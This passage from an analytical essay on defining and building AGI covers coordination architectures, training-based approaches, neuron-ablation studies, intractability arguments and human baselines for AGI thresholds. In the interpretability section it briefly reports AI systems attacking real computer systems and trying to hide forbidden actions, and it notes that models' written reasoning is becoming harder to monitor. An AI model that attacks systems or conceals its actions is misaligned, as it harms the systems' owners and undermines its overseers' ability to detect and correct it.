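The terms $\mathrm{IC}_i$ are built-in costs, comparable to pain or hunger, and the terms $\mathrm{TC}_j$ are costs the machine has learned to predict. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, and so determines the machine's objective.

Suppose Nadia can take a taxi for £60 and arrive on time, or a coach for £12 and arrive twenty minutes late. If the configurator counts each minute of lateness as £2, the coach's total is £52, so she takes the coach. If it counts each minute as £3, the coach's total is £72, so she takes the taxi. The world model, the actor and the facts are the same in both cases, and her decision changes only because the configurator supplied a different weight.

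The design therefore depends heavily on how the configurator learns its job. It has to detect that the old plan has failed, switch from quick action to planning, and turn "get to the interview" into smaller goals such as "find the coach stop". LeCun discusses at length how to train the world model, but he leaves open for future investigation how the configurator could learn to break a complex task into subgoals. He argues for a single configurable world model because it would let the machine reuse knowledge from one situation in another, and because it might explain why people can concentrate on only one demanding task at a time. He has also suggested, in what he calls a folk theory, that consciousness is the working of the configurator.

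### Why it is hard to assign the work

A coordinator such as LeCun's must decide which module does what, and finding the best division can take an enormous amount of computation. Scientific American gives this as a reason to prefer a workspace, since optimal delegation is NP-hard, meaning no known method finds the best answer quickly in every case. Ten subtasks can be divided among five modules in nearly ten million ways, and twenty subtasks in about 95 trillion.

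However, a computer can easily find the best assignment if each worker takes exactly one task and the costs don't affect each other. The problem is hard when workers have limited capacity, or when one worker's result changes the cost of another's task, as it usually does in planning. A mind also doesn't need the best assignment. Nadia only needs a good enough way to reach Leeds, and managers can run companies without solving NP-hard problems.

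Learning to delegate is probably the more serious obstacle. Engineers have met it in mixture-of-experts models, in which a small network called a router decides how much to use each of several larger networks, the experts. The output for an input $x$ is

$$y = \sum_i g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the answer from expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it. Edoardo Ponti of the University of Edinburgh describes a chicken-and-egg problem here. The router can't learn where to send an input until the experts are good at different things, and the experts can't become good at different things until the router sends them different inputs.

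At the start of training, two experts may be equally bad, and the router may by chance give one a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3. Each expert is corrected after a mistake in proportion to its weight, so the first learns more than twice as fast. As its answers improve, the router gives it more weight, and the second may end up almost unused. Developers commonly add a penalty for using the experts unequally. This keeps all of them in use, but a router can distribute inputs evenly and still send them to the wrong experts.

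Choosing only one option also makes a network harder to train. Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which traces an error back through small, continuous changes. This works for a network that relies 80 per cent on one option and 20 per cent on another, because it can shift the proportions slightly, but not for a workspace that admits one item and excludes the rest. Yoshua Bengio, who helped to develop the softer method, and his colleagues have since designed "generative flow" networks that choose one option at random, using learned probabilities. Bengio wants the system to make a single choice because he thinks that a narrow bottleneck forces it to find simple rules that explain a lot.

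The circularity remains without a coordinator. In a workspace, a module has to learn how strongly to offer its information. Whether a strong offer is worthwhile depends on how well the other modules use the information, and they can learn to use it only if it sometimes gets into the workspace.

### Coordinating language models

Since 2023 developers have been able to build agents around a language model that can already recall facts, do arithmetic and draft a plan. Coordination is then largely left to the harness, the software that gives the model its memory, tools and instructions. Subasioglu and Subasioglu point to two attempts to apply the older architectures to these agents. CoALA organises them around separate memories, a fixed set of possible actions and a decision cycle, much as the Common Model does. Robert Wray, James Kirk and Laird have catalogued design patterns that recur in older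 architectures and used them to identify what current agents lack. Subasioglu and Subasioglu's own account of what they call true intelligence includes a network of many experts and an "orchestration layer", but they report no working system.

*A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs* (2025), by Taylor Webb, Shanka Subhra Mondal and Ida Momennejad, describes a system that combines several planning functions. The researchers found that a language model could often do the individual jobs that planning requires, such as predicting the result of a move, noticing an illegal move or dividing a goal into smaller ones, but had trouble combining them without help. So they gave each job to a separate copy of the model, with its own instructions, and wrote a fixed procedure for passing results between the copies. On the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between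 pegs, the system solved 74 per cent of the problems, while GPT-4 alone solved 11 per cent.

This is unusually clear evidence that coordination is a separate problem, because the parts were the same in both conditions. It is less informative about newer models, because since GPT-4's release in 2023 developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, and these models can do more of the coordination themselves. Webb and colleagues also wrote the coordination procedure by hand, whereas LeCun's configurator would have to learn one.

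Dividing the work can also make performance worse. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams of agents in 180 configurations. A team with a central coordinator did 81 per cent better than one agent on a financial task whose parts could be done in parallel. But every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than one agent on a task that required many steps in sequence. Replanning after a missed train is mostly sequential. Nadia has to find the coach before she can know when she will arrive, and she can't usefully ring the interviewer until she knows that.

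## Leaving the functions for training to find

All these difficulties arise when someone designs a mind part by part. Human minds evolved without a list of faculties or a plan for coordinating them. Animals varied, and some left more offspring than others, over several hundred million years. An AI developer can try something similar by training a large network on a broad task with a great deal of data, and letting it develop whatever functions the task requires. If this works, the developer doesn't need the list of functions that the usual definition of AGI fails to provide.

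### The case for general methods

The best-known argument for this approach is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which machines learn from rewards. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power are the most effective, by a large margin. The cost of computation keeps falling exponentially. If it halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten. A researcher who plans around today's computers can improve a program only by adding human knowledge of the problem, which often works for the length of one project. As computing power grows, however, a program that can use it overtakes hers. In chess, for example, programs that relied on massive search beat programs built around a human understanding of the game.

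Sutton's second lesson, reproduced in *The bitter lesson of AI research*, is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Sutton argues that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and build in only the methods that let a system discover such things. On this view, Burnell's ten faculties would be the wrong design for an engineer to work from, even if they described people perfectly.

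However, a general method still needs a goal that can be scored. A chess program wins or loses, so more computing power has an obvious use. The goal of being as capable as a human mind doesn't give a training program a score to improve.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas proposes predicting the next word of a text as the missing task. As Musser reports, Agüera y Arcas thinks this is unlike other narrow tasks because a system can't do it well without learning grammar and a good deal about the world. If the next word in a detective novel is the murderer's name, a good guess may depend on who was lying and whether a small man could have moved the body. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it gives a system a much broader ability. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, since language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

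He accepts that language doesn't have this role in people, who can still play chess after losing language. But he says language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. Researchers can check that claim by looking inside the models.

### What training has produced

The general-purpose models of late 2026 are strong evidence for leaving the functions to training. Goertzel told Musser that OpenAI's Astra model does nothing he couldn't do himself, but does it faster, so he gets more done. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers produce such abilities mainly by training a network, without first writing separate components for planning and understanding people.

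Some researchers have looked for specialised parts in trained models by damaging them, much as neurologists learn from strokes. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed a method from brain scanning, in which neuroscientists find a person's language areas by comparing brain activity during the reading of sentences and of, say, lists of invented words. The group made this kind of comparison for the units of language models, the artificial neurons that each output a number, and then disabled the units that responded more strongly to language. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) reports that the models became significantly worse at language tasks. When the group extended the method to reasoning, the results were mixed.

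Almost any damage can harm a network, so the effect of targeted damage has to be compared with that of random damage. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports this comparison for a grammar test called BLiMP. Disabling the 0.5 per cent of units most involved in grammar lowered performance by 5.34 per cent on average, against 0.97 per cent for randomly chosen units. Disabling the top 5 per cent lowered it by 15.17 per cent, but disabling as many random units was nearly as harmful, at 12.72 per cent. If the targeted units are specialised, they make up a very small part of the network.

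*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects to the usual method of disabling a unit by setting its output to zero. If the output is normally far from zero, this may push the whole network into a state it never encountered in training. AlKhamissi and colleagues might therefore have found a few unusual units that affect every function. The same doubt applies to *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), in which researchers set a core group of a model's parameters to zero. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by several orders of magnitude. This shows that the parameters were essential, but not that only language depended on them.

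Han and colleagues used a gentler method. They wrote pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they estimated how much the model's preference between the answers would change if the neuron behaved as it does on the other problem:

$$r_i \approx \left(a_i^{\text{alt}} - a_i^{\text{orig}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}$$

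Here $a_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $a_i^{\text{alt}}$ are the neuron's activity on the two problems, and $L$ is how strongly the model favors one answer over the other. A neuron scores highly if its activity differs between the problems and the answer is sensitive to that difference.

Han and colleagues did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. The average overlap in these neurons was 12.9 per cent between tasks from the same domain and 3.0 per cent between tasks from different domains. They then replaced the activity of one task's top neurons with their activity on the alternative problems, and measured how much accuracy fell on the other tasks.

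| Source of the altered neurons | Fall on other tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Models with altered language neurons made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason. Altering the neurons for physical reasoning instead led to well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, had a division between language and everything else but none among the kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the divisions among kinds of reasoning come with the ability to reason, and not just from the different vocabulary of the tasks.

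Agüera y Arcas therefore seems wrong to say that the models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. But the finding supports his larger argument, because training on text produced partly separate machinery, which nobody had specified, for four kinds of thinking. Similarly, Han and colleagues cite work by Katharina Dobs and others in which image networks trained to recognise both faces and objects split into a subnetwork for each. Some self-monitoring may also appear this way. An October 2025 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* gives evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states.

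The parts do not match separate functions very neatly, though. With an overlap of 12.9 per cent, even two tasks in the same domain mostly depend on different top neurons. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to reproduce the types of aphasia in a model. Researchers could isolate circuits for particular language functions, but the resulting types of impairment were highly entangled. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) presents evidence that models handle theory of mind together with pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker implies). Human brains also seem to use overlapping areas for these two.

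How separate the parts look also depends on how researchers measure them. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a search for Chinese and English neurons in 17 models. Disabling the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but disabling the English neurons reliably hurt English more in only five. Under another measure of a neuron's importance, only the claim that most models have some language-specific structure still held.

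For a builder who relies on training, it isn't much of a problem if the functions aren't separate, because she only needs them to be present.

### Learning that lasts

However, models don't reliably have some functions. The clearest example is lasting learning from experience. A new employee usually keeps what she learns and gets better at her job over several months, but developers normally fix a language model's parameters before releasing it. The model can learn a new task from examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning, but it loses what it learned once that input is gone. In September 2026 Musser still listed learning among the things current models couldn't do.

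Developers have partial remedies. A harness can save notes and return them to the model in a later session, which would probably be enough to pass Hendrycks's test of remembering cartoon aliens. Notes work less well for skills, because a translator who has spent a year on one novelist develops a feel for the sentences that she couldn't fully write down. Developers can also train the model again on its recent experience, but the same parameters support many abilities, and changing them to improve one can damage another, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting.

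There is also disagreement about how much models learn through in-context learning. Deep Learning with Python's *Future of AI* argues that they don't really acquire new skills from examples, but retrieve small functions memorised in training and apply them to the task. This may be right about the mechanism, but it doesn't imply that models can only repeat themselves, since programmers write new software largely by combining functions from existing libraries. The more obvious limitation is that models don't keep the new combinations for later tasks.

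More training of the same kind won't remove that limitation. It can make a model better at using its notes, but it can't make parameters change if the developer has fixed them. Evolution, by contrast, could favour brains that keep changing throughout life, because animals that remembered where they had found water left more offspring. With a language model, someone has to notice that lasting learning is missing and change the design.

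Sutton could reply that a way to keep learning is the kind of general method he wanted researchers to build in. That seems right, so the gap isn't evidence against *The Bitter Lesson*. It does count against the stronger idea that a builder needs no list of functions at all. The builder may be able to leave out planning and theory of mind but still need a short list of the ways a mind learns.

Learning from few examples might belong on that list too. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to consume the whole internet, and that it would read far less than a person and learn better. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) explains why this is hard. An enormous number of rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner with limited data and time has to start with a restricted set of possibilities. Evolution may have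 given children some of those restrictions. If so, training a model from scratch has to replace both evolution and childhood learning, which makes the amount of data it needs less surprising. Anyone who wants a machine to learn as quickly as a child would then have to supply the restrictions or find a way for the machine to acquire them.

### Whether a mind is too hard to learn

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that this approach is hopeless because learning human-like behaviour from data is computationally intractable. Roughly, this means that the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 100, $100^3$ steps is a million, while $2^{100}$ steps is about $10^{30}$. A faster computer hardly helps with the second number.

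The argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions:

1. Human behaviour results from some computation, so a program that produces it exists.
2. Dr Ingenia can sample pairs of a situation and something a human might do in it, free of errors and bias.
3. She can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet.
4. Her program has to fit within a size limit $K$, and human-like programs may be quick to run.
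5. The program has to do only slightly better than chance, and she needs only a reasonable probability of finding it.

The fifth condition is very generous. Let $c$ be the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be one a human might show, and $p$ the chance that her program picks such a behaviour in a newly sampled situation. Dr Ingenia has to find, with probability at least $\delta(n)$, a program for which

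$$p \ge c + \epsilon(n)$$

where $n$ is the length of a situation's description. The margins $\delta(n)$ and $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. Suppose every situation calls for a yes or a no and humans give only one of the two. With $n = 100$ and $d = 2$, a program that is right 50.01 per cent of the time would be good enough.

The proof relies on a puzzle that computer scientists already consider intractable, following work by Shuichi Hirahara. Someone supplies labelled examples and promises that either a small, fast program predicts every label correctly or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The puzzle is to say which is true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples several times and test the resulting programs on fresh ones. If any of them did noticeably better than guessing,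 she would know the first case was true, and if none did, the second would be likely. She could therefore solve the puzzle quickly, so if the puzzle is intractable, her learning method can't exist.

van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in exponentially many situations. They add that building a mind piece by piece is no easier, because a builder who could make the pieces and put them together would have solved the intractable problem. If they are right, the argument is just as bad for someone working from a list of faculties.

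Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a serious flaw in the proof. Dr Ingenia's examples are first described as human behaviour, but the proof allows them to come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. Human behaviour has a lot of structure, such as the rules that chess players follow, while the labels in the puzzle could come from a cryptographic function designed to look random. A method might learn well from people and fail on the cryptographic function. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

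Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would imply that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in the standard ImageNet collection, although machines have done so for years. It would even imply that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Someone repairing the proof would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it includes something unlearnable. Encryption might be an example, since people can encrypt messages with pen and paper. Guerzhoy replies that the task may become easy if the data include the written steps. If the data leave out a secret key, the learner is certain to fail, but that failure is not very interesting. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks learn easily from photographs because their design suits images, and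 another design might suit human behaviour.

Guerzhoy's later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing them is an intractable problem, then either we owe our existence to exponentially good luck or P equals NP, which would mean that many problems computer scientists believe to be intractable are not. The argument is suggestive, but Dr Ingenia's task is harder than evolution's, because she has to match the behaviour of an existing species, while evolution only had to produce something that survived. Evolution's success is weaker evidence that a machine can learn to be human-like than that a process without a list of functions can reach human-level intelligence, which is what most AGI developers want.

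Guerzhoy's objection defeats the theorem as a claim about minds. The inference that existing systems fail even the slightly-better-than-chance standard also looks doubtful. Han's six models averaged between 81 and 85 per cent in each domain, though 46 tasks are a tiny sample of human behaviour. Still, nobody has proved that training will produce a human-level mind, as Guerzhoy agrees, so anyone who calls AGI inevitable needs another argument. Van Rooij and colleagues' advice to test apparent human-likeness rigorously is also sound, and doesn't depend on the theorem.

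### Knowing what training has produced

If training succeeds, the builder has a machine with the right functions but not necessarily an account of what they are. Anthropic writes of large language models on its research page that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have tried to explain much smaller networks completely (Hilton, 2026, *AlgZoo*). The largest one they think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and they failed to fully explain one with 432 despite substantial effort.

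Other researchers are more optimistic. Many researchers had come to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, partly because a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes this mixing mostly to faults in that early model's design. After ordinary improvements, with no change in the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises related work on language models, in which removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations increased the model's error by only 2.9 per cent. testingthewaters also notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether such results apply to their unpublished designs.

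Even if Cammarata is right, a builder who can interpret every neuron doesn't yet know what functions the machine has. She is roughly like Newell's reader who knows all the operations in FORTRAN but hasn't seen the program. A neuron that responds to broken promises might contribute to sympathy, negotiation or deception, depending on how the rest of the network uses its output.

Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve more directly. A year later Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. That team now concentrates on research likely to help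 safety work within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include urgent practical needs, such as catching misbehaviour as it happens, so the change doesn't mean that a complete account is impossible, but a builder can't count on having one soon.

She can't rely on the machine's own explanations either. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Lindsey expects this to become less informative about the functions they are using as they do more of their thinking without putting it into words, and cites OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

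Training can also produce functions that nobody wanted. Lindsey mentions AI systems that have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not supposed to take. A designer who works from a list at least knows which functions she meant to include, but when a trained system misbehaves, Anthropic's researchers have to investigate afterwards what it was "thinking".

A judge is in a better position than the builder because she can test a system without examining how it works inside. Burnell and colleagues propose tests that suit designed and trained minds equally well. But they also want tasks that isolate each ability, so that a failure reveals a particular weakness, and a judge must name the abilities before she can choose such tasks. If she leaves out lasting learning, a model that forgets everything overnight could pass thousands of tests that each take an afternoon or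 less.

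## Choosing which humans and what level to match

After choosing which abilities to test, a judge still has to decide what counts as a human score on each. Suppose a machine translates a Portuguese newspaper article with three small mistakes. It has done better than nearly every adult in Norway would, about as well as a good language student, and worse than a professional translator. The comparison also changes if the people have a dictionary, or ten minutes instead of an hour. "Human-level" therefore becomes a definite standard only when someone specifies a group of people, a standing within that group (such as the median or the top one per cent), and the conditions of the task. AGI researchers have made these choices very differently.

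### An educated adult or a cross-section

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the well-educated adult as their standard. They look for abilities that these adults frequently have, and they exclude a "superhuman aggregate" of everything such people know between them. This fits the ordinary idea of a human mind. We don't expect one person to be a cardiologist, a tax lawyer and an organist, so a machine shouldn't have to be all three to match a human.

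They don't say how much education is enough, though, which matters for questions as specialised as theirs. Their examples of general knowledge include the role of the Guardian Council in Iran, the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, and contrapposto, a relaxed and slightly twisted stance, in ancient sculpture. Plenty of graduates could answer one of these, but far fewer could answer all three. If 90 per cent of well-educated adults had each of ten abilities, and having one made no difference to the chance of having another, only about 35 per cent would have all ten.

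Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier efforts like this one lack robust comparisons with human performance. They propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education (a high school education in the United States). They want a broad sample because human abilities vary so much, but they limit it to educated adults because real situations require knowledge that usually comes with adulthood and schooling. A polling company could recruit these people, unlike an ideal educated adult. However, it would first need to know which country's adults to represent, and Burnell and colleagues don't specify this.

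### Percentiles of skilled adults

The earlier Google DeepMind scheme uses several levels instead of one threshold. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) call a system an "Emerging" AGI if it is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans. They placed the ChatGPT of September 2023 at the lowest level, "Emerging", and thought "Competent" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI. The levels are useful because people who disagree about which one counts as AGI can still agree that a system has moved up.

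The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill, so the comparison group for writing English is adults who are literate and fluent in it. Without this restriction, percentiles would be misleading for any rare skill. If 2 per cent of a country's adults can read Japanese, a student who struggles through a children's book is in the top 2 per cent of adults, but perhaps in the bottom tenth of readers of Japanese.

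The drawback is that the comparison group changes with every task. The machine has to match the median lawyer on contracts, the median nurse on symptoms and the median reader of Japanese on Japanese. Such a machine would resemble a workforce more than a person, and Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to avoid that. Morris and colleagues soften the requirement to "most" tasks. They decline to give a percentage, though they expect it to be very high and probably not 100.

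Morris and Legg worked on both Google DeepMind schemes, but the schemes set very different standards. The median adult with a high-school education reads no Japanese, so a system that could read even a little would beat the 2026 baseline but fall far short of the 2023 one.

### Typical people and exceptional ones

Legg has also proposed a threshold based on what ordinary people do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his scale, in which minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg* paraphrases the lower threshold as the point where an AI no longer fails in ways that would surprise us in a person.

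The case for minimal AGI is that ordinary people plainly have human minds, so a standard they couldn't meet needs further justification. Asking whether a failure would be surprising in a person also picks out the oddest weaknesses of AI systems, such as their trouble with counting letters. But the answer depends on which person the judge imagines. Failing a chemistry question would be surprising for a chemistry lecturer but not for someone who never studied the subject.

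Small changes in the wording also matter. In an earlier post, Legg described AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that this subtly redefined AGI and moved the goalposts from a public discussion the two had held a year before. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus still doubted that machines were close to meeting Legg's definition. The later wording of minimal AGI seems weaker still, because a machine can do a task without doing it better than people typically do. For example, it might write a usable letter of complaint that is worse than one a typical adult would write.

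Hassabis requires much more, defining AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have ("And I mean all"), according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. In Mathrubhumi's *Hassabis cited opportunities for AI to advance science, medicine, drug discovery* (2026), he also says a true general intelligence shouldn't be as uneven as systems that can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but sometimes still make mistakes in elementary mathematics.

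A good argument for this standard is that Einstein had a human brain, so a machine that can't do what he did lacks an ability that a human mind can have. Hassabis also worries about companies using AGI as a marketing term, and a high threshold makes that harder. But the machine must now match the best person who has ever lived at each ability. Hassabis mentions Einstein, Picasso and Mozart, and none of them could have done the work of the other two.

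Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that Hassabis proposed a test for AGI at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The test would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," Hassabis said. The test has the merit of requiring an original idea. In an interview transcribed in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he similarly notes that machines play the board game Go at world-champion level but did not invent it.

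However, the test fits his definition rather badly. A system could pass with one extraordinary ability and still make the elementary mistakes he complains about. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it. The 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier than it looks, because the training data would include Einstein's work on special relativity from 1905 and his principle of equivalence from 1907, the starting point for the general theory.

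Several groups have tried versions of the test. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, summarises a *Nature* report on them. Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900, described the photoelectric effect to it, and gave it the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead to general relativity. The model mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Nick Levine and colleagues trained another model on text from before 1930 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because historical archives contain wrong dates and mixed-up documents.

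These failures reveal little about the strongest current models, which can't take the test because their training data covers relativity. The test requires training a new model on old text, and there is much less of it. Hla's model has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 22 billion tokens (AI Productivity, *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*), both tiny by current standards. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a more careful version, in which an expert committee would choose a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen and provide a dataset of everything known before it. They acknowledge that keeping later knowledge out of that dataset would be a large job.

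| Standard | Which people | What standing | On what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-educated adult | Adults with an unstated amount of education | Abilities they frequently have | Ten domains |
| Cross-section | Adults with upper secondary education | Median or 99th percentile | All ten faculties |
| Competent AGI | Adults who have the skill in question | Median | Most cognitive tasks |
| Minimal AGI | Most people | Typical ability | Tasks most people do |
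| Full range | Everyone who has ever lived | The best | All cognitive abilities |

### Beating the median on everything

Burnell and colleagues discuss a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties they list. Few people would do so, although this may sound like only a slightly above-average person.

Half of the sample is above the median on any one faculty. If the faculties were independent, so that someone's memory didn't help predict their attention, the proportion above the median on all ten would be $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores were jointly normal, meaning that any weighted sum of them follows a bell curve, the proportion would be exactly 1 in 11.

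The proof is short. Take eleven independent draws, $Z_0, Z_1, \ldots, Z_{10}$, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let a person's score on faculty $i$ be

$$X_i = \frac{Z_i - Z_0}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Each score has mean 0 and variance $(1 + 1)/2 = 1$. Two different scores share only $Z_0$, so their correlation is $\mathrm{Var}(Z_0)/2 = 0.5$, as required. Means, variances and correlations determine a joint normal distribution, so these scores have the same joint distribution as the ones we supposed. A person is above the median on faculty $i$ when $Z_i > Z_0$, and on all ten faculties only when $Z_0$ is the smallest of the eleven draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of being above the median on all ten is $1/11$.

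A correlation of 0.5 between faculties is a reasonable guess. It would arise if a general factor accounted for half the variation in every faculty, and half is at the top of the usual range for diverse mental tests. Faculty scores that average many tests might correlate more strongly. But even with correlations of 0.8, only about 23 per cent of people would be above the median on all ten faculties, so most people would fail a standard that required matching the median on each.

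The same proof shows how uneven ordinary people's abilities are. Because $Z_0$ is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven draws, a person is equally likely to be above the median on any number of the ten faculties, from none to all. Out of eleven people, on average, one is above every median, one is below every median, and nine are above some and below others. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above all ten medians can match the capabilities of at least 50 per cent of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half below the median differs from one faculty to the next, so a system barely above every median would outscore about one person in eleven on all ten.

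Under the same assumptions, many more people qualify if the definition requires only "most" faculties. About 45 per cent are above the median on at least six of the ten. Only about 1 person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten, another result that Burnell and colleagues discuss. They also mention a somewhat stronger test, matching the best score in the sample on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

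A judge may still have good reason to set a minimum for all ten faculties, since excellent arithmetic shouldn't make up for having no lasting memory. But that minimum could be much lower than the median. If she required only the 5th percentile on each faculty, about three-quarters of people would pass, while a machine that completely lacked one would almost certainly fail. This seems a better reading of "as capable as a human" than requiring the median on every faculty, which is closer to describing an unusually well-rounded human.

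### Testing people and machines alike

Any of these percentiles requires scores from real people. Burnell and colleagues want the people and the AI system to do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format, access to tools and any worked examples. Evaluators would then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty.

Tool access is the most awkward of these conditions. If a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures how well it searches. Giving the human participants a search engine too makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory. Burnell and colleagues think evaluators will have to decide which tools to allow for each test, and should at least give humans and systems the same access.

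They also want evaluators to report how uncertain each score is, and they name three main sources of uncertainty. First, the tasks may be badly worded or too similar. Second, the tasks may not isolate the faculty they are meant to measure, or the system may have seen them in training. Third, a generative AI system can give very different answers when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps.

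The size of the human sample also adds uncertainty, particularly near the top of the human range. If a system's true standing is the 98th percentile and evaluators compare it with 100 randomly chosen people, it has a 13 per cent chance ($0.98^{100}$) of beating all of them. Evaluators therefore need thousands of participants to distinguish the 98th percentile from the 99th.

Current practice falls far short of this protocol. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines from evaluations of general-purpose models, and found shortcomings in how researchers had obtained them. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to reliably measure the differences between human and model performance behind common claims that models are "super-human".

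*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced tests of answering questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit for participants, and only one gave their screen resolution.

They then measured how much such details matter, using 960 questions from ten of these tests and 153 participants. Some participants saw an image for only 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked, and the question came either before or after the image. In the main online study, which reduced every question to two possible answers, people got 66.9 per cent right when they glimpsed the image and then read the question, and 81.0 per cent when they read the question first and took as long as they wanted. On one of the tests, the viewing conditions changed accuracy by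 24 percentage points.

Of the 20 AI models that Kang and colleagues tested, 13 scored above people who had only a glimpse, but just 6 scored above people who knew the question and had unlimited viewing time. So seven models were better or worse than humans depending on the conditions under which people were tested, which most reports don't mention. They recommend the second condition as the standard because it best matches how models take these tests.

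Even that condition doesn't show the most that people can do. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95 per cent, while Kang's participants managed 60.6 per cent at best. The two figures come from different selections of questions and different answer formats. Kang and colleagues also suspect that some details were too small to see on a fixed-size screen, which would mean the test partly measured the display rather than mental ability. They suggest letting people zoom in.

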